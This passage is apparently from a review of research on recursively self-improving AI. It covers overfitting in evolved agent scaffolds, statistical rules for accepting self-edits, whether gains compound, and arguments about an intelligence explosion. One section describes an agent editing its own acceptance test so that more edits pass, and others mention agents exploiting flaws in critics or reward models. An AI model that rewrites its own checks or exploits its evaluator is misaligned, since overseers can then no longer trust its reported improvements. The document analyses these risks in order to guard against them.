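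Few other researchers have run a test like this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of these. But only four, including STOP and MetaRSI, started an earlier and a later improver from identical systems with matched budgets. Seven others compared a run with a changing improver to a run with a fixed one. Many of the rest froze some other part, such as the evaluator, or compared the system with a different method. *Who Improves the Robot?* similarly concludes that few systems in the wider literature update their improvement procedure, and fewer show that the update makes later improvement more effective.

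One careful test found no difference between a human-designed agent and the agent it produced when each was used to improve another agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent repeatedly edits an inner agent that does machine-learning research. After 50 steps, the researchers moved the best inner agent into the outer role and compared it with the original outer agent. They call this an ignition test because they expect gains to accelerate only if each new agent runs the loop better than its predecessor. Both outer agents started with the same inner agent and ran for 50 steps, three times each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782.

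The researchers call the result inconclusive, since three runs per agent are too few to detect a modest difference. They add that the promoted agent was not obviously worse at the job. The result is still less encouraging than the one for hyperagents, perhaps because the agents started from different points. Zhang and colleagues' first meta agent was deliberately simple and nearly always failed to fix the mathematics grader, so it had plenty of room to improve. AIDE²'s first outer agent was already capable and had been refined by people, and its inner agent had been through 50 steps of improvement before the test began.

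### Overfitting, luck, cost and the frozen model

A system that picks the best of many agents by testing them on the same problems may overfit to those problems. On the 60 Polyglot problems used for selection, the Mendel Gödel Machine's score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. When the researchers froze the evolved scaffold and tested it on two sets of unfamiliar software problems, it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, so most of the improvement did not carry over. In the same study, the scaffold that HGM had evolved scored 3.4 points lower than the starting agent on one of those sets. This is the closest thing here to an independent test of HGM, though it comes from the developers of a rival method.

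Zhang and colleagues answer this objection by testing on separate problems and, for the robot, on a different goal. Their Polyglot result fell from 34 per cent on the selection problems to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark, although the initial agent also did worse there. They accept that hiding the test problems stops agents from learning the answers but not from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. Reusing the same problems for every selection also inflates the best score by chance.

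Luck also affects whole runs. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found that only 20 of the 90 studies repeated the full improvement loop and tested the outcome of at least two runs. Most either ran the loop once or did not give the number of runs. The developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of their best candidates, and 19 of them had originally scored above their retest average. *Hyperagents* used five runs of each version, which is better than usual, but some of its intervals are still wide. Without an archive, the median score on paper review was zero and the interval extended to 0.56.

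Runs are few mainly because each takes so much time and money. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and some $22,000 in language model fees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run of 100 rounds on papers and robots uses about 84 million tokens, 33 million for editing and the rest for testing. Budgets also affect how a gain should be interpreted. Of the 90 studies, 33 gave their baseline the same budget as the full system. In the others, sampling more answers from the original system might have produced some of the gain.

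The last objection is that most of these systems can't change the language model that writes the edits. On this view, the scaffold only brings out abilities the model already had, and the model's developers deserve most of the credit. STOP's failure with weaker models supports this view, as does the way hyperagents kept reproducing a textbook selection rule.

The DGM and HGM researchers reply that their scaffolds are not tied to one model. HGM evolved its best agent with a small model, GPT-5 mini, and the agent then matched leading human-designed agents on another version of SWE-bench when it ran on the larger GPT-5. This shows that the scaffold itself is useful, but not that it would keep improving with the model held fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that their scores level off within a few hundred rounds. They suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluator are the cause, but the frozen model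 could equally be responsible. Switching to a stronger model at the plateau, and changing nothing else, would help to separate these explanations.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* formalises the objection. If the model, the software it works on and the feedback all stay fixed, then a fixed program with access to the same resources can simulate everything a DGM does, including edits to its improver. Self-modification therefore can't let the system compute anything that no fixed program with those resources could. This result concerns only what is computable, not how quickly. STOP's later improver still found better solutions than its first, although a fixed program can simulate every version of it.

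## How much self-modification the data can support

A system that edits itself has to tell real improvements from lucky ones with limited data. For example, most of the Mendel Gödel Machine's gain disappeared on unfamiliar problems. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out how much a system can change before its data stop supporting any general guarantee about its errors.

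### The union of everything a system can reach

Their theorem concerns a standard kind of guarantee called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Let $R$ now stand for the share of wrong answers on new examples. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a number of examples $m$ after which some learner achieves

$$R(\hat f) \le R(f^*) + \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta$$

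whatever distribution the data come from. A designer can therefore calculate $m$ before seeing any data. For yes-or-no labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

This classical result assumes that the class stays fixed, whereas a self-modifying system may exchange its class for another. Wang and colleagues therefore take every class $H$ that the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes, and combine them all into one:

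$$G = \bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H, \qquad G \text{ is PAC learnable} \iff \mathrm{VC}(G) < \infty$$

The proof applies the classical result to $G$. If $G$ has finite capacity, then with enough examples the training error is close to the true error for every function in $G$ at once, including the one the system ends up with. If $G$ has infinite capacity, then for any $m$ there are $2m$ points that $G$ can label in every possible way. A learner trained on $m$ examples has no information about the labels of at least half of these points. For some labelling, it will get half of those wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4, even though $G$ contains a function that makes no mistakes.

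The mathematics is old, but the choice of $G$ is new. Limiting the capacity of each class does not limit the capacity of their union. Suppose an agent stores its answers in a lookup table and can rewrite any entry. Each version contains exactly one function and so has zero capacity, but together the versions include every possible function.

### Five kinds of change

Wang and colleagues sort self-modifications along five axes, according to their effect on the reachable functions.

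| Axis | Example of a change | Effect on the reachable functions |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A new step size or optimiser | None, if the class stays the same |
| Representational | Extra terms in a formula | Adds to them directly |
| Architectural | More layers, or a new tool | Adds to them through the functions the new design can express |
| Substrate | A different machine or kind of memory | Usually none |
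| Metacognitive | A new rule for accepting edits | Can restrict them |

The main example combines the first two axes. An agent labels numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. It can switch between a few optimisers, and it can raise $d$ by one whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ crosses zero at most $d$ times, so the class of such classifiers has capacity $d + 1$. Switching optimisers does not change this capacity. The union of all the classes the agent can reach has finite capacity only if the designer sets a maximum degree.

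The danger arises when some labels are wrong. Suppose the true label is plus when $x^2$ exceeds 1/3, and 10 of the agent's 100 examples are mislabelled. A polynomial of degree 2 can match the true rule, but it then scores only 90 per cent on those examples. One of degree 99 can score 100 per cent by also fitting the 10 mistakes, but it will do worse on new points. An agent that measures its utility by its fit to the 100 examples therefore has a reason to keep raising the degree.

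Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents are certain to cross the boundary, but only if their utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity, which few designers would add. For agents without this bonus, the theorem shows that they can cross the boundary if nothing stops them, but not how often they would.

Changes on the algorithmic axis can't repair infinite capacity, but they do affect overfitting. For a type of gradient descent with smooth errors, the expected gap between training error and true error is at most

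$$\frac{2LG_0}{m}\, M e^{\beta M}$$

where $M$ is the sum of all the step sizes and $L$, $G_0$ and $\beta$ measure how steep and how curved the error can be. If all three equal 1 and $m$ is 10,000, the limit is 0.012 for $M = 3$. For $M = 10$ it is 44, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The result also requires a schedule of step sizes that does not depend on the training examples, so it excludes an agent that adjusts its step size after looking at its results.

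On the substrate axis, moving a learner to another general-purpose computer changes how fast it learns but not how many examples it needs. Moving it to a machine with a fixed number of memory states can make a learnable problem unlearnable. For example, the rule "plus if $x$ is at least $k$", for whole numbers $x$ and $k$, has a capacity of only 1, but a machine with a hundred states can't store every possible $k$.

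### A margin and a cap

To keep a system on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The system trains a candidate on one set of data and tests it on a separate validation set of $n$ examples. If $\hat R_V$ is the error on the validation set, the first condition is

$$\hat R_V(\text{old}) - \hat R_V(\text{new}) \ge 2\epsilon_V + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having and $\epsilon_V$ is the uncertainty of the validation scores. The second condition is that the new class must lie inside a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most $K$. The two are connected, because

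$$\epsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant. The uncertainty counts twice because the old version may look worse than it is by $\epsilon_V$ and the new version may look better than it is by the same amount. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

This limits the number of edits the system can accept. If the error starts at 0.30, the best function in the family has an error of 0.10, and $\tau$ is 0.02, the system can accept at most $0.20/0.02 = 10$ edits.

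In practice it will accept fewer. With a capacity of 100, 95 per cent confidence and the constant set to 1 for illustration, $\epsilon_V$ is about 0.10 for 10,000 validation examples. An edit then needs a measured gain of about 0.22, which is more than the 0.20 available, so even a perfect edit would normally fail. With a million examples, $\epsilon_V$ falls to about 0.01 and the required gain to 0.04. A typical accepted edit would have a true gain of about that size, so it could accept roughly five.

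### Reusing the validation data

The margin is so wide because it has to cover every function in the family at once. For a single edit tested on 10,000 fresh examples, a standard method can confirm an improvement with 95 per cent confidence if the measured gain is only about 0.024. But self-improving systems usually test many edits on the same examples, and the best score among many is partly luck. Suppose an agent tries 30 edits that have no effect on its true accuracy of 70 per cent, and each version's score on 200 questions varies independently. The best of the 30 will score about 77 per cent on average, so an agent that keeps the highest-scoring version would record a gain of about seven points without having improved.

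Wang and colleagues' margin allows unlimited reuse of the validation data, because the guarantee covers whichever function the search finds. This holds only if the designer fixes the family, the cap and the margin before anyone looks at that data. If the system tunes any of them on the data, it needs a fresh validation set or a scheme that limits how much each test reveals.

The alternative is to collect fresh data for every test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the probability that the system ever accepts an edit that is no improvement. If that limit is 0.05, the $k$-th test can use up $0.05/(k(k+1))$ of it, since these shares add up to 0.05 over an endless series. When an edit has a true gain of $\mu$, a simple version of the test accepts it with probability at least $1 - \beta$ if

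$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is that test's share. For a gain of 0.02 and a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, the first test needs about 59,000 examples, the tenth about 92,000 and the hundredth about 126,000. The first ten together need about 800,000. So with a similar amount of data, this method can detect gains half as large as the wide margin can, but it runs out after about a dozen tests, whether or not the edits were any good.

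A betting scheme can reach a decision sooner when the evidence is clear. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate answers a validation question correctly, and by 0.5 whenever only the old version does. If the candidate is no better, the expected sum never grows, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Eight wins without a loss bring the sum to 25.6, so the program can stop and accept the edit with 95 per cent confidence.

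Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several acceptance rules on agents that edit their own scaffolds. They used three benchmarks and two language models, with 200 validation examples, 30 rounds and five runs in each of the six settings. Under the usual rule of accepting any edit with a higher score, 46 per cent of accepted edits showed no improvement on a separate test. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' method avoided such mistakes by accepting almost no edits, with one accepting none and the other accepting three across all its runs. With 200 examples, the simple test above would require a measured gain of about 19 points on its first use.

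Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, uses the betting scheme with a looser target. It limits the expected proportion of accepted edits that lose at least a set amount. It also sets a higher threshold for candidates tested on examples it has used before. Only 2.8 per cent of the edits it accepted were no improvement, but the guarantee is much weaker than that result, since the settings permitted up to 30 per cent of accepted edits to lose ten points or more. The guarantee also assumes that reused examples make a bad candidate look better by no more than a chosen amount, which Gao and colleagues have no method of estimating from data.

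The final scores differed less than the error rates suggest. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, and the usual rule gained 23.6. Many of the useless edits must therefore have done little harm, or later edits made up for them. Some may have been improvements too small to detect with a test of 300 questions.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an endless series of statistical tests whose total risk of accepting bad edits stays finite in the usual way. It argues that if good and bad edits produce overlapping evidence, the expected number of good edits accepted stays finite too, whichever test is used. For example, suppose the evidence for good edits is on average one standard deviation higher than for bad ones, and a total risk of 0.05 is shared equally among the tests. If every edit is good, the best possible test accepts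 an average of 0.6 edits out of 10, 1.9 out of 1,000 and 5 out of 100,000.

Scrivens's limit assumes that the overlap between good and bad edits' test results never shrinks. Wu and colleagues' formula allows each test to use more data than the last, which separates good edits from bad ones more clearly. To keep the same chance of accepting a good edit, the hundredth test needs only about twice as many examples as the first, and the number grows slowly after that. A system with a growing supply of data can therefore escape Scrivens's limit, which applies when the amount of evidence per edit is fixed.

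### Protecting the test from the system

Suppose the agent with a million validation examples can edit its own acceptance test. Setting $\epsilon_V$ to zero would halve the gain it requires, from 0.04 to 0.02. Accepted edits would then no longer be reliably better. The change would still look like an improvement by the agent's own measure, because more edits would pass and the validation score would rise faster.

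Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee depend on the test staying intact. The designer can make the test impossible to change, have something outside the system enforce it, or require every change to the test to preserve the cap on capacity. The last option needs a second test to check that requirement, and the second test needs protection too. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully solve this regress. The system again needs a fixed outer level, which earlier limited what it could improve and here is a condition for trusting its improvements.

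Wu and colleagues accept a fixed level, a protected layer that no edit can rewrite. It holds the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of how much of the error allowance has been used. The record matters as much as the other two because an agent that could reset its count of tests would regain the whole allowance.

Even a protected test has limits, because no general procedure can recognise every improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that adding randomness to the test or hiding it from the proposer does not remove this limit. A test can avoid mistakes if it scores programs over a limited running time and considers a limited number of proposals, but it is then correct only about that limited score, which can rise with every accepted edit while the true score falls. For instance, a test that runs each program for an hour can't detect that an edit which speeds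 up the program by leaking memory will crash it on the second day.

### Learning without a uniform guarantee

A method that loses the PAC guarantee can still learn. Stone's theorem shows that nearest-neighbour prediction can do so despite its unlimited capacity, although no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for all distributions.

A self-modifying system can do the same by raising its cap as data arrive. Suppose the cap is the square root of the number of validation examples. At 10,000 examples the cap is 100 and $\epsilon_V$ is about 0.10, while at a million the cap is 1,000 and $\epsilon_V$ is about 0.03. Capacity grows without limit and the uncertainty still shrinks. The practical danger is that capacity will grow faster than the data. Wang and colleagues allow for a growing cap, but point out that it gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data instead of one guarantee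 for all.

A finite capacity can also be too large for the bound to be useful. A program of 10,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about $2^{80{,}000}$ possible versions, so the capacity of all of them together is at most about 80,000. An agent that can rewrite its code freely within that length meets the theorem's condition, but by the formula above it would need about 8 million validation examples to bring $\epsilon_V$ down to 0.10. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems select on a few dozen or a few hundred problems, so bounds of this kind give no useful guarantee for them.

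Large neural networks also perform far better on new data than such bounds predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that even if a fixed network performs well, a system that keeps accepting larger classes on limited evidence is not guaranteed to do so. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is only weak evidence that such a system will fail. Testing a particular system on unfamiliar problems is a better way to tell whether it has overfitted.

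The theorem's assumptions about data are harder to meet. The theorem requires independent examples from one fixed distribution, but a self-play model generates its own tasks and changes them as it learns. Once Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer had drifted, success on its problems no longer reliably indicated success on the original statements. A separate validation set helps if it comes from the work the system will do, but that work may change too. Wang and colleagues suggest statistical tools for dependent or shifting data and expect the reachable union to remain the right thing to measure, although their proofs don't cover these cases.

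### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a more basic doubt about whether any learning procedure can be better than another. Suppose there are five possible inputs, each labelled plus or minus, so 32 functions are possible. After a program has seen three of the labels, four functions still fit. For each unseen input, two of the four give plus and two give minus, so every prediction method is right half the time on average. The same holds for any number of inputs. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) states the general result that all computable prediction methods have the same expected success if every possible world is equally likely.

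No edit to an update rule can therefore improve the average over all possible problems. Gains on some problems come with losses on others, as when the meta-learning program did better on $ax^2$ and worse on $x^3$. Adding an outer loop doesn't change this, because under the same assumption past tasks carry no information about the next one.

Replies to the no-free-lunch theorems mostly question the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls it hostile to induction. Almost all of those functions have no pattern, so experience is useless from the outset. Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005) made this reply for meta-learning. They assume only that the process that supplies our learning problems favours some functions over others. A meta-learner can then discover from past tasks which functions those are,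 so a designer doesn't have to specify them. They consider this assumption reasonable because everyone who learns from experience already makes it.

The reply rebuts the claim that all learners are equal, but meta-learning needs somewhat more than Giraud-Carrier and Provost's assumption. Future tasks must come from the same process as past ones, and the outer loop must be able to express a bias that suits them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) gives a more modest justification. Many standard algorithms take a model as input, and learning theory can show that they use it well without showing that the model is right.

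### How many tasks it takes to learn a bias

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how much data an outer loop needs when all its tasks come from one source. The program searches a family of hypothesis classes for one that contains a good solution to most tasks. In his main example, all tasks share a neural network with $W$ weights that turns each input into $k$ features, and each task has its own simple formula with $k + 1$ parameters for combining them.

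For a fixed accuracy and confidence, Baxter showed that the following numbers of tasks, $n$, and of examples per task, $m$, are enough, up to constants:

$$n \sim W, \qquad m \sim k + 1 + \frac{W}{n}$$

Each task needs enough examples to fit its own $k + 1$ parameters, plus a share of the examples needed to fit the $W$ shared weights. If $k$ is 10 and $W$ is 10,000, a single task needs about 10,000 examples, leaving out the constants. With 100 tasks, each needs only 111, or 11,100 in total, which is barely more than one task needs alone. For the features to be likely to suit new tasks as well, the program must train on the order of 10,000 tasks, but it can then learn each new one from about 11 examples.

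The result adds to Wang and colleagues' theorem by showing that related tasks can reduce the data self-modification needs. A program that faces one task has no basis for preferring one class in the family, so it needs enough data for the union of them all. With many related tasks, it can learn which class to keep and then needs much less data per task, as long as some class in the family captures the structure the tasks share.

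People, rather than the outer loop, have to choose the family of function classes, which Baxter calls the learner's "hyper-bias". If the family contains only the class of all possible functions, the outer loop has nothing to narrow down. If no class in it suits the tasks, more tasks will not help. Baxter argues, correctly, that choosing a broad family of networks is usually much easier than choosing good features by hand. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks, so an average of 0.05 allows up to one task in ten to have an error of 0.5.

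Later work has improved the rates for particular cases. In Baxter's general bound, halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many tasks. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves a bound for squared-error training under which it takes about twice as many, up to factors for the size of the network and the confidence required. The proof relies on a condition that holds when differences in error between networks become less variable as the networks approach the best one. (Baxter had the faster rate only for a program that fits its training data perfectly, or for errors measured in relative terms.)

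The number of examples per task can also be very small. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) covers tasks that use the same linear formula to turn $d$ inputs into a score, and each task has its own threshold above which it labels examples plus. Two examples per task are enough, because a plus and a minus from the same task show which should score higher. But the program needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ tasks, or about 10,000 for 100 inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

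These figures are best read as a guide to how the need for data grows. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) notes that Baxter-type bounds tend to be loose for deep networks, which may need far fewer tasks than the bounds imply.

All of them assume that new tasks resemble the old ones. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents whose test tasks come from a different distribution, and concludes that extra training tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the new setting. One term in its error bound stays above zero even with infinitely many tasks. This is an upper bound, so the actual error could be lower, but more tasks would not reduce the toy program's error on the cubic.

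## When improvement compounds and when it runs out

Even with plenty of data and a protected test, a system's gains may shrink each round, eventually to nothing. Whether they do depends on what each improvement contributes to the next.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag sets two conditions for a round of improvement to show recursive gain. First, the old system must have helped produce its successor, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the successor was produced. Second, the successor must be better at making the next improvement, either by making a comparable one with less work or by making a larger one with the same work and the same outside information.

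Each improvement is measured relative to the system that made it. If a program scores 50 and its successor scores 60, the useful comparison is between the work the program needs to get from 50 to 60 and the work its successor needs to get from 60 to 70. Comparing the work each needs to reach 60 would be pointless, because the successor is already there.

Sunehag's worked example is a program that looks up words in an unordered catalogue of all 16 four-bit words. To find 0000, the program divides the catalogue into words that begin with 0 and words that begin with 1. It then divides the first group by its second bit, and so on until it has isolated the word. It keeps every group it makes. When the next request is for 1000, the program can start from the stored group of words that begin with 1. Each of four such requests makes two more words quick to find, so the improvement is the same size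 each time. The number of instructions needed falls from 735 to 598, then 525, then 484. Undoing the first division made in one round makes the next round take just as many instructions, which confirms that the saving comes from the stored groups.

The search procedure in this example never changes, so a system can show recursive gain without rewriting its update rule. Rewriting the rule also does not guarantee gain, as the self-referential systems described earlier illustrate.

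Recursive gain of this kind has a limit. If the first improvement takes $w_0$ steps and every improvement takes at least one, each reduction saves at least one whole step, so there can be at most $w_0 - 1$ reductions in a row. A program that starts at $10^{20}$ steps and halves the work every time reaches a single step after about 66 rounds. The limit applies only while the size of the improvement and the amount of outside information stay fixed, so to continue for longer, a system must move on to larger improvements or receive more information. The result does not guarantee that a system will get near the limit, and the catalogue program's savings ended after three reductions.

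### Adding up the gains

The self-applied compiler described earlier, an example Yampolskiy takes from a 2012 article by Francis Heylighen, soon stops improving. In the illustrative figures, the first gain is 20 per cent and the second is 3 per cent, or 0.15 times the first. Even if the gains continued forever, each 0.15 times the one before, the compiler would end up only about 24 per cent faster than it began.

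In general, write $g_k$ for the gain in round $k$. If some fixed number $r$ below 1 satisfies

$$\frac{g_{k+1}}{g_k} \le r \quad \text{for every } k, \qquad \text{then} \qquad g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \dots \le \frac{g_1}{1-r}$$

and the total can never pass that limit. If the ratio stays at 1 or above, the total grows for ever. The difficult case is a ratio that stays below 1 but creeps up towards it. Gains of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on never add up to more than 1.65. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually pass any total, although they need more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10. A run of shrinking gains is therefore not proof of a ceiling, and half a dozen rounds, which is all that many self-play experiments have run, can't distinguish these cases.

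The sum also leaves out time. Suppose a system designs computer chips, and each new design doubles the number of operations the system can carry out per day. Each chip takes more operations to design than the last. The table shows how many days each round takes if the first takes 100.

| Work needed for each new design | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by half | 100 | 75 | 56 | 42 |
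| Doubles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triples | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |

In the first row, infinitely many rounds would fit into 400 days. The process would accelerate until it reached the physical limits of chips, well before that point. Yet no round shows recursive gain, because each improvement takes more work than the one before. The pace rises only because the system's capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty of the improvements. Sunehag makes the same point about science and engineering as a whole, where progress can speed up in calendar time while comparable advances take more and more work.

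### The bootstrap fallacy

Some researchers have argued that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they call the belief in such a machine the bootstrap fallacy. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, collected the arguments on both sides. The case against unlimited self-improvement has four premises:

1. Every program built to improve itself has stopped at a disappointingly low level.
2. Every animal that learns, including each individual human, reaches a ceiling.
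3. A learner needs a strong inductive bias to be fast, and a strong bias restricts what it can learn.
4. A learner with a weak bias can't cope with problems of any real size.

On this view, every usable learner has a ceiling.

The evidence for the first premise is half a century of failed attempts at self-improving AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, already listed self-improvement as a topic. Later programs either learned from experience within an area fixed in advance, or were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Lenat's EURISKO came closest to self-improvement before it stopped producing new ideas. The evidence for the second premise includes the fact that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. Humans learn a great deal in childhood but then settle into a stable understanding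 of the world.

Hall replies that the first two premises generalise from learners below a threshold he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. If this threshold exists, failures below it are weak evidence about what happens above it. He gives several reasons to think it does. No factory can reproduce itself, but living cells can, so a general failure among machines doesn't prove that something is impossible. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and it continued past single-celled life, where it might have been expected to stop. Neanderthals had brains 10 per cent larger than ours but left their technology essentially unchanged for 100,000 years, which suggests to Hall that modern humans acquired some general ability that Neanderthals lacked.

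Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, can find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. This is weaker support for continued improvement than it seems, because approximations can keep getting better in principle while each step takes far more computation than the last.

Hall considers the scientific community his best example. Limited memory, a short life and fixed habits hold back each scientist, but there is no obvious upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. Copies of a machine as capable as a scientist could form a community of their own. The example also counters the premises about bias, because a community can try many biases and eventually find one that fits some part of reality, while one person may never escape the wrong one. In the terms used earlier, the community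 acts as an outer loop that searches over biases. This can work because the real world, unlike the world of the no-free-lunch theorems, has patterns to find.

The example supports unlimited learning better than it supports compounding, because the number of scientists has also kept growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research effort. By Sunehag's definition, that is improvement without recursive gain. A community of machines would save time by working in parallel but would use more computation in total. Sunehag reports an estimate by Toby Ord, based on results OpenAI published for a security benchmark, that four AI agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen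 agents needed about twice as many again.

The first premise has become weaker since 2007. Hall himself expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Programming is now one of the things AI systems do best, so the old failures are a poor guide to how well a program can now improve its own code. But the newer systems haven't improved without limit either, and systems such as Hyperagents level off within a few hundred rounds.

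Hall thought that machines would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before feedback could become unlimited. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. As Yampolskiy summarises it, the argument is a proof by induction:

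1. Some AI system can design a slightly more capable one.
2. An increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.
3. The new system can therefore design a better one in turn, and after enough generations the result is superintelligent.

Chalmers calls the second premise the proportionality thesis, and nearly all of the argument depends on it. Capability can rise with every generation and still level off. Suppose capability is a single number and every system designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. The 49th successor is then more than 100 times as capable as the first system. If instead the first successor is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, no system is ever more than about 22 per cent better than the first.

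One reason to doubt the thesis, which Chalmers raises himself, is the correlation obstacle, meaning that the abilities people care about may not go along with the ability to design better software. The experiments with coding agents showed a mild form of this, since an agent's own test score only weakly predicted the success of its descendants.

Yampolskiy adds that a system may become more complex as it becomes more capable. It might then need disproportionately more intelligence to understand itself, and even if it began with a full understanding of its own design, it could lose that understanding. Some tasks also limit how well any system can perform. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program that already plays it perfectly cannot improve, however intelligent it becomes.

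Even if the thesis is true and design ability rises in exact proportion to intelligence, each generation's gain can still shrink if the easy improvements come first. A designer with 10 per cent more ability produces a 10 per cent better successor only if the problem is no harder than last time. Cunningham and colleagues object to I. J. Good's original argument for an intelligence explosion on this ground, since a machine that can design better machines doesn't necessarily set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find.

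The thesis can't be tested directly without an agreed scale of intelligence, because the same system might be twice as capable as its predecessor on one scale and only 10 per cent better on another. Comparing amounts of work avoids part of this problem, since it needs only an agreed task and a count of steps, but someone still has to decide which improvements are comparable.

### Can a closed loop gain anything?

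Another argument for a ceiling is based on information. Suppose a program improves itself without outside input or randomness. Anyone who has the first version and knows $n$ can reproduce the $n$-th version by running the process. The $n$-th version therefore contains at most about $\log_2 n$ bits of information beyond the first, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. Mahoney proved a result of this kind, and Yampolskiy takes it to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

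Yampolskiy also offers an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting is part of how it solves the problem, so the original program could already solve it.

Both arguments are sound about information and about what a program can compute in unlimited time, but neither covers the computation required. Sunehag gives the example of a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw. The rules of chess determine every entry, so the table adds almost no information to them. Yet producing it takes enormous computation, and a program that has the table can answer at once. A closed system can improve in the same way, by working out and storing the consequences of what it already contains.

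Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out what a closed system needs if it is to keep improving. He imagines a learning agent inside a system that receives nothing from outside, and an observer who judges the agent's performance but can't pass the verdict back in. The agent then needs:

- feedback that is informative and agrees with the observer's judgement
- experience that covers everything the observer cares about
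- enough memory and computing power.

Schaul expects the third condition to matter less as computers improve. The feedback condition is harder to meet because the observer's verdict stays outside the system, so the agent must learn from a substitute, such as a reward formula or a trained critic. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct the feedback. If the agent finds a flaw in the critic, further training makes it better at exploiting that flaw. Even a critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher is no help if the agent never produces the better answer.

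Schaul's example of a closed system that could work is a program that writes mathematical proofs. It contains a proof checker, a collection of open conjectures and a growing store of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent receives a reward for each new proof that passes the checker. It gradually learns to break problems into reusable lemmas, and in principle might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a proof checker doesn't accept wrong proofs.

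He finds no existing training signal good enough for language in general. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but it is a poor match for what people want from the model and can't take it beyond that text. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences keeps the system closed, but an agent can exploit it, and it becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text.

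Schaul proposes that the agent play many narrow language games, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. The system then needs a critic only to judge, after seeing the results, which games do more good than harm. The critic's job is easier but still necessary, and Schaul accepts that the process could drift from what the observer wants.

A fixed evaluator doesn't have to impose a low ceiling on improvement. Sunehag proves that for any list of systems a program can enumerate and simulate, there is a single fixed evaluator with endlessly many levels, and the work each system needs to reach a level grows without limit as the levels rise. The proof constructs these levels artificially, by ruling out whatever the systems could produce with little work, so they need not correspond to anything useful. Still, the result shows that when a loop stops improving on a fixed benchmark,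 the cause may be that benchmark's limited range rather than the use of a fixed evaluator.

### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also make a model worse with every round. Chen and colleagues list this model collapse, in which models lose both accuracy and variety, as a characteristic failure of self-improvement.

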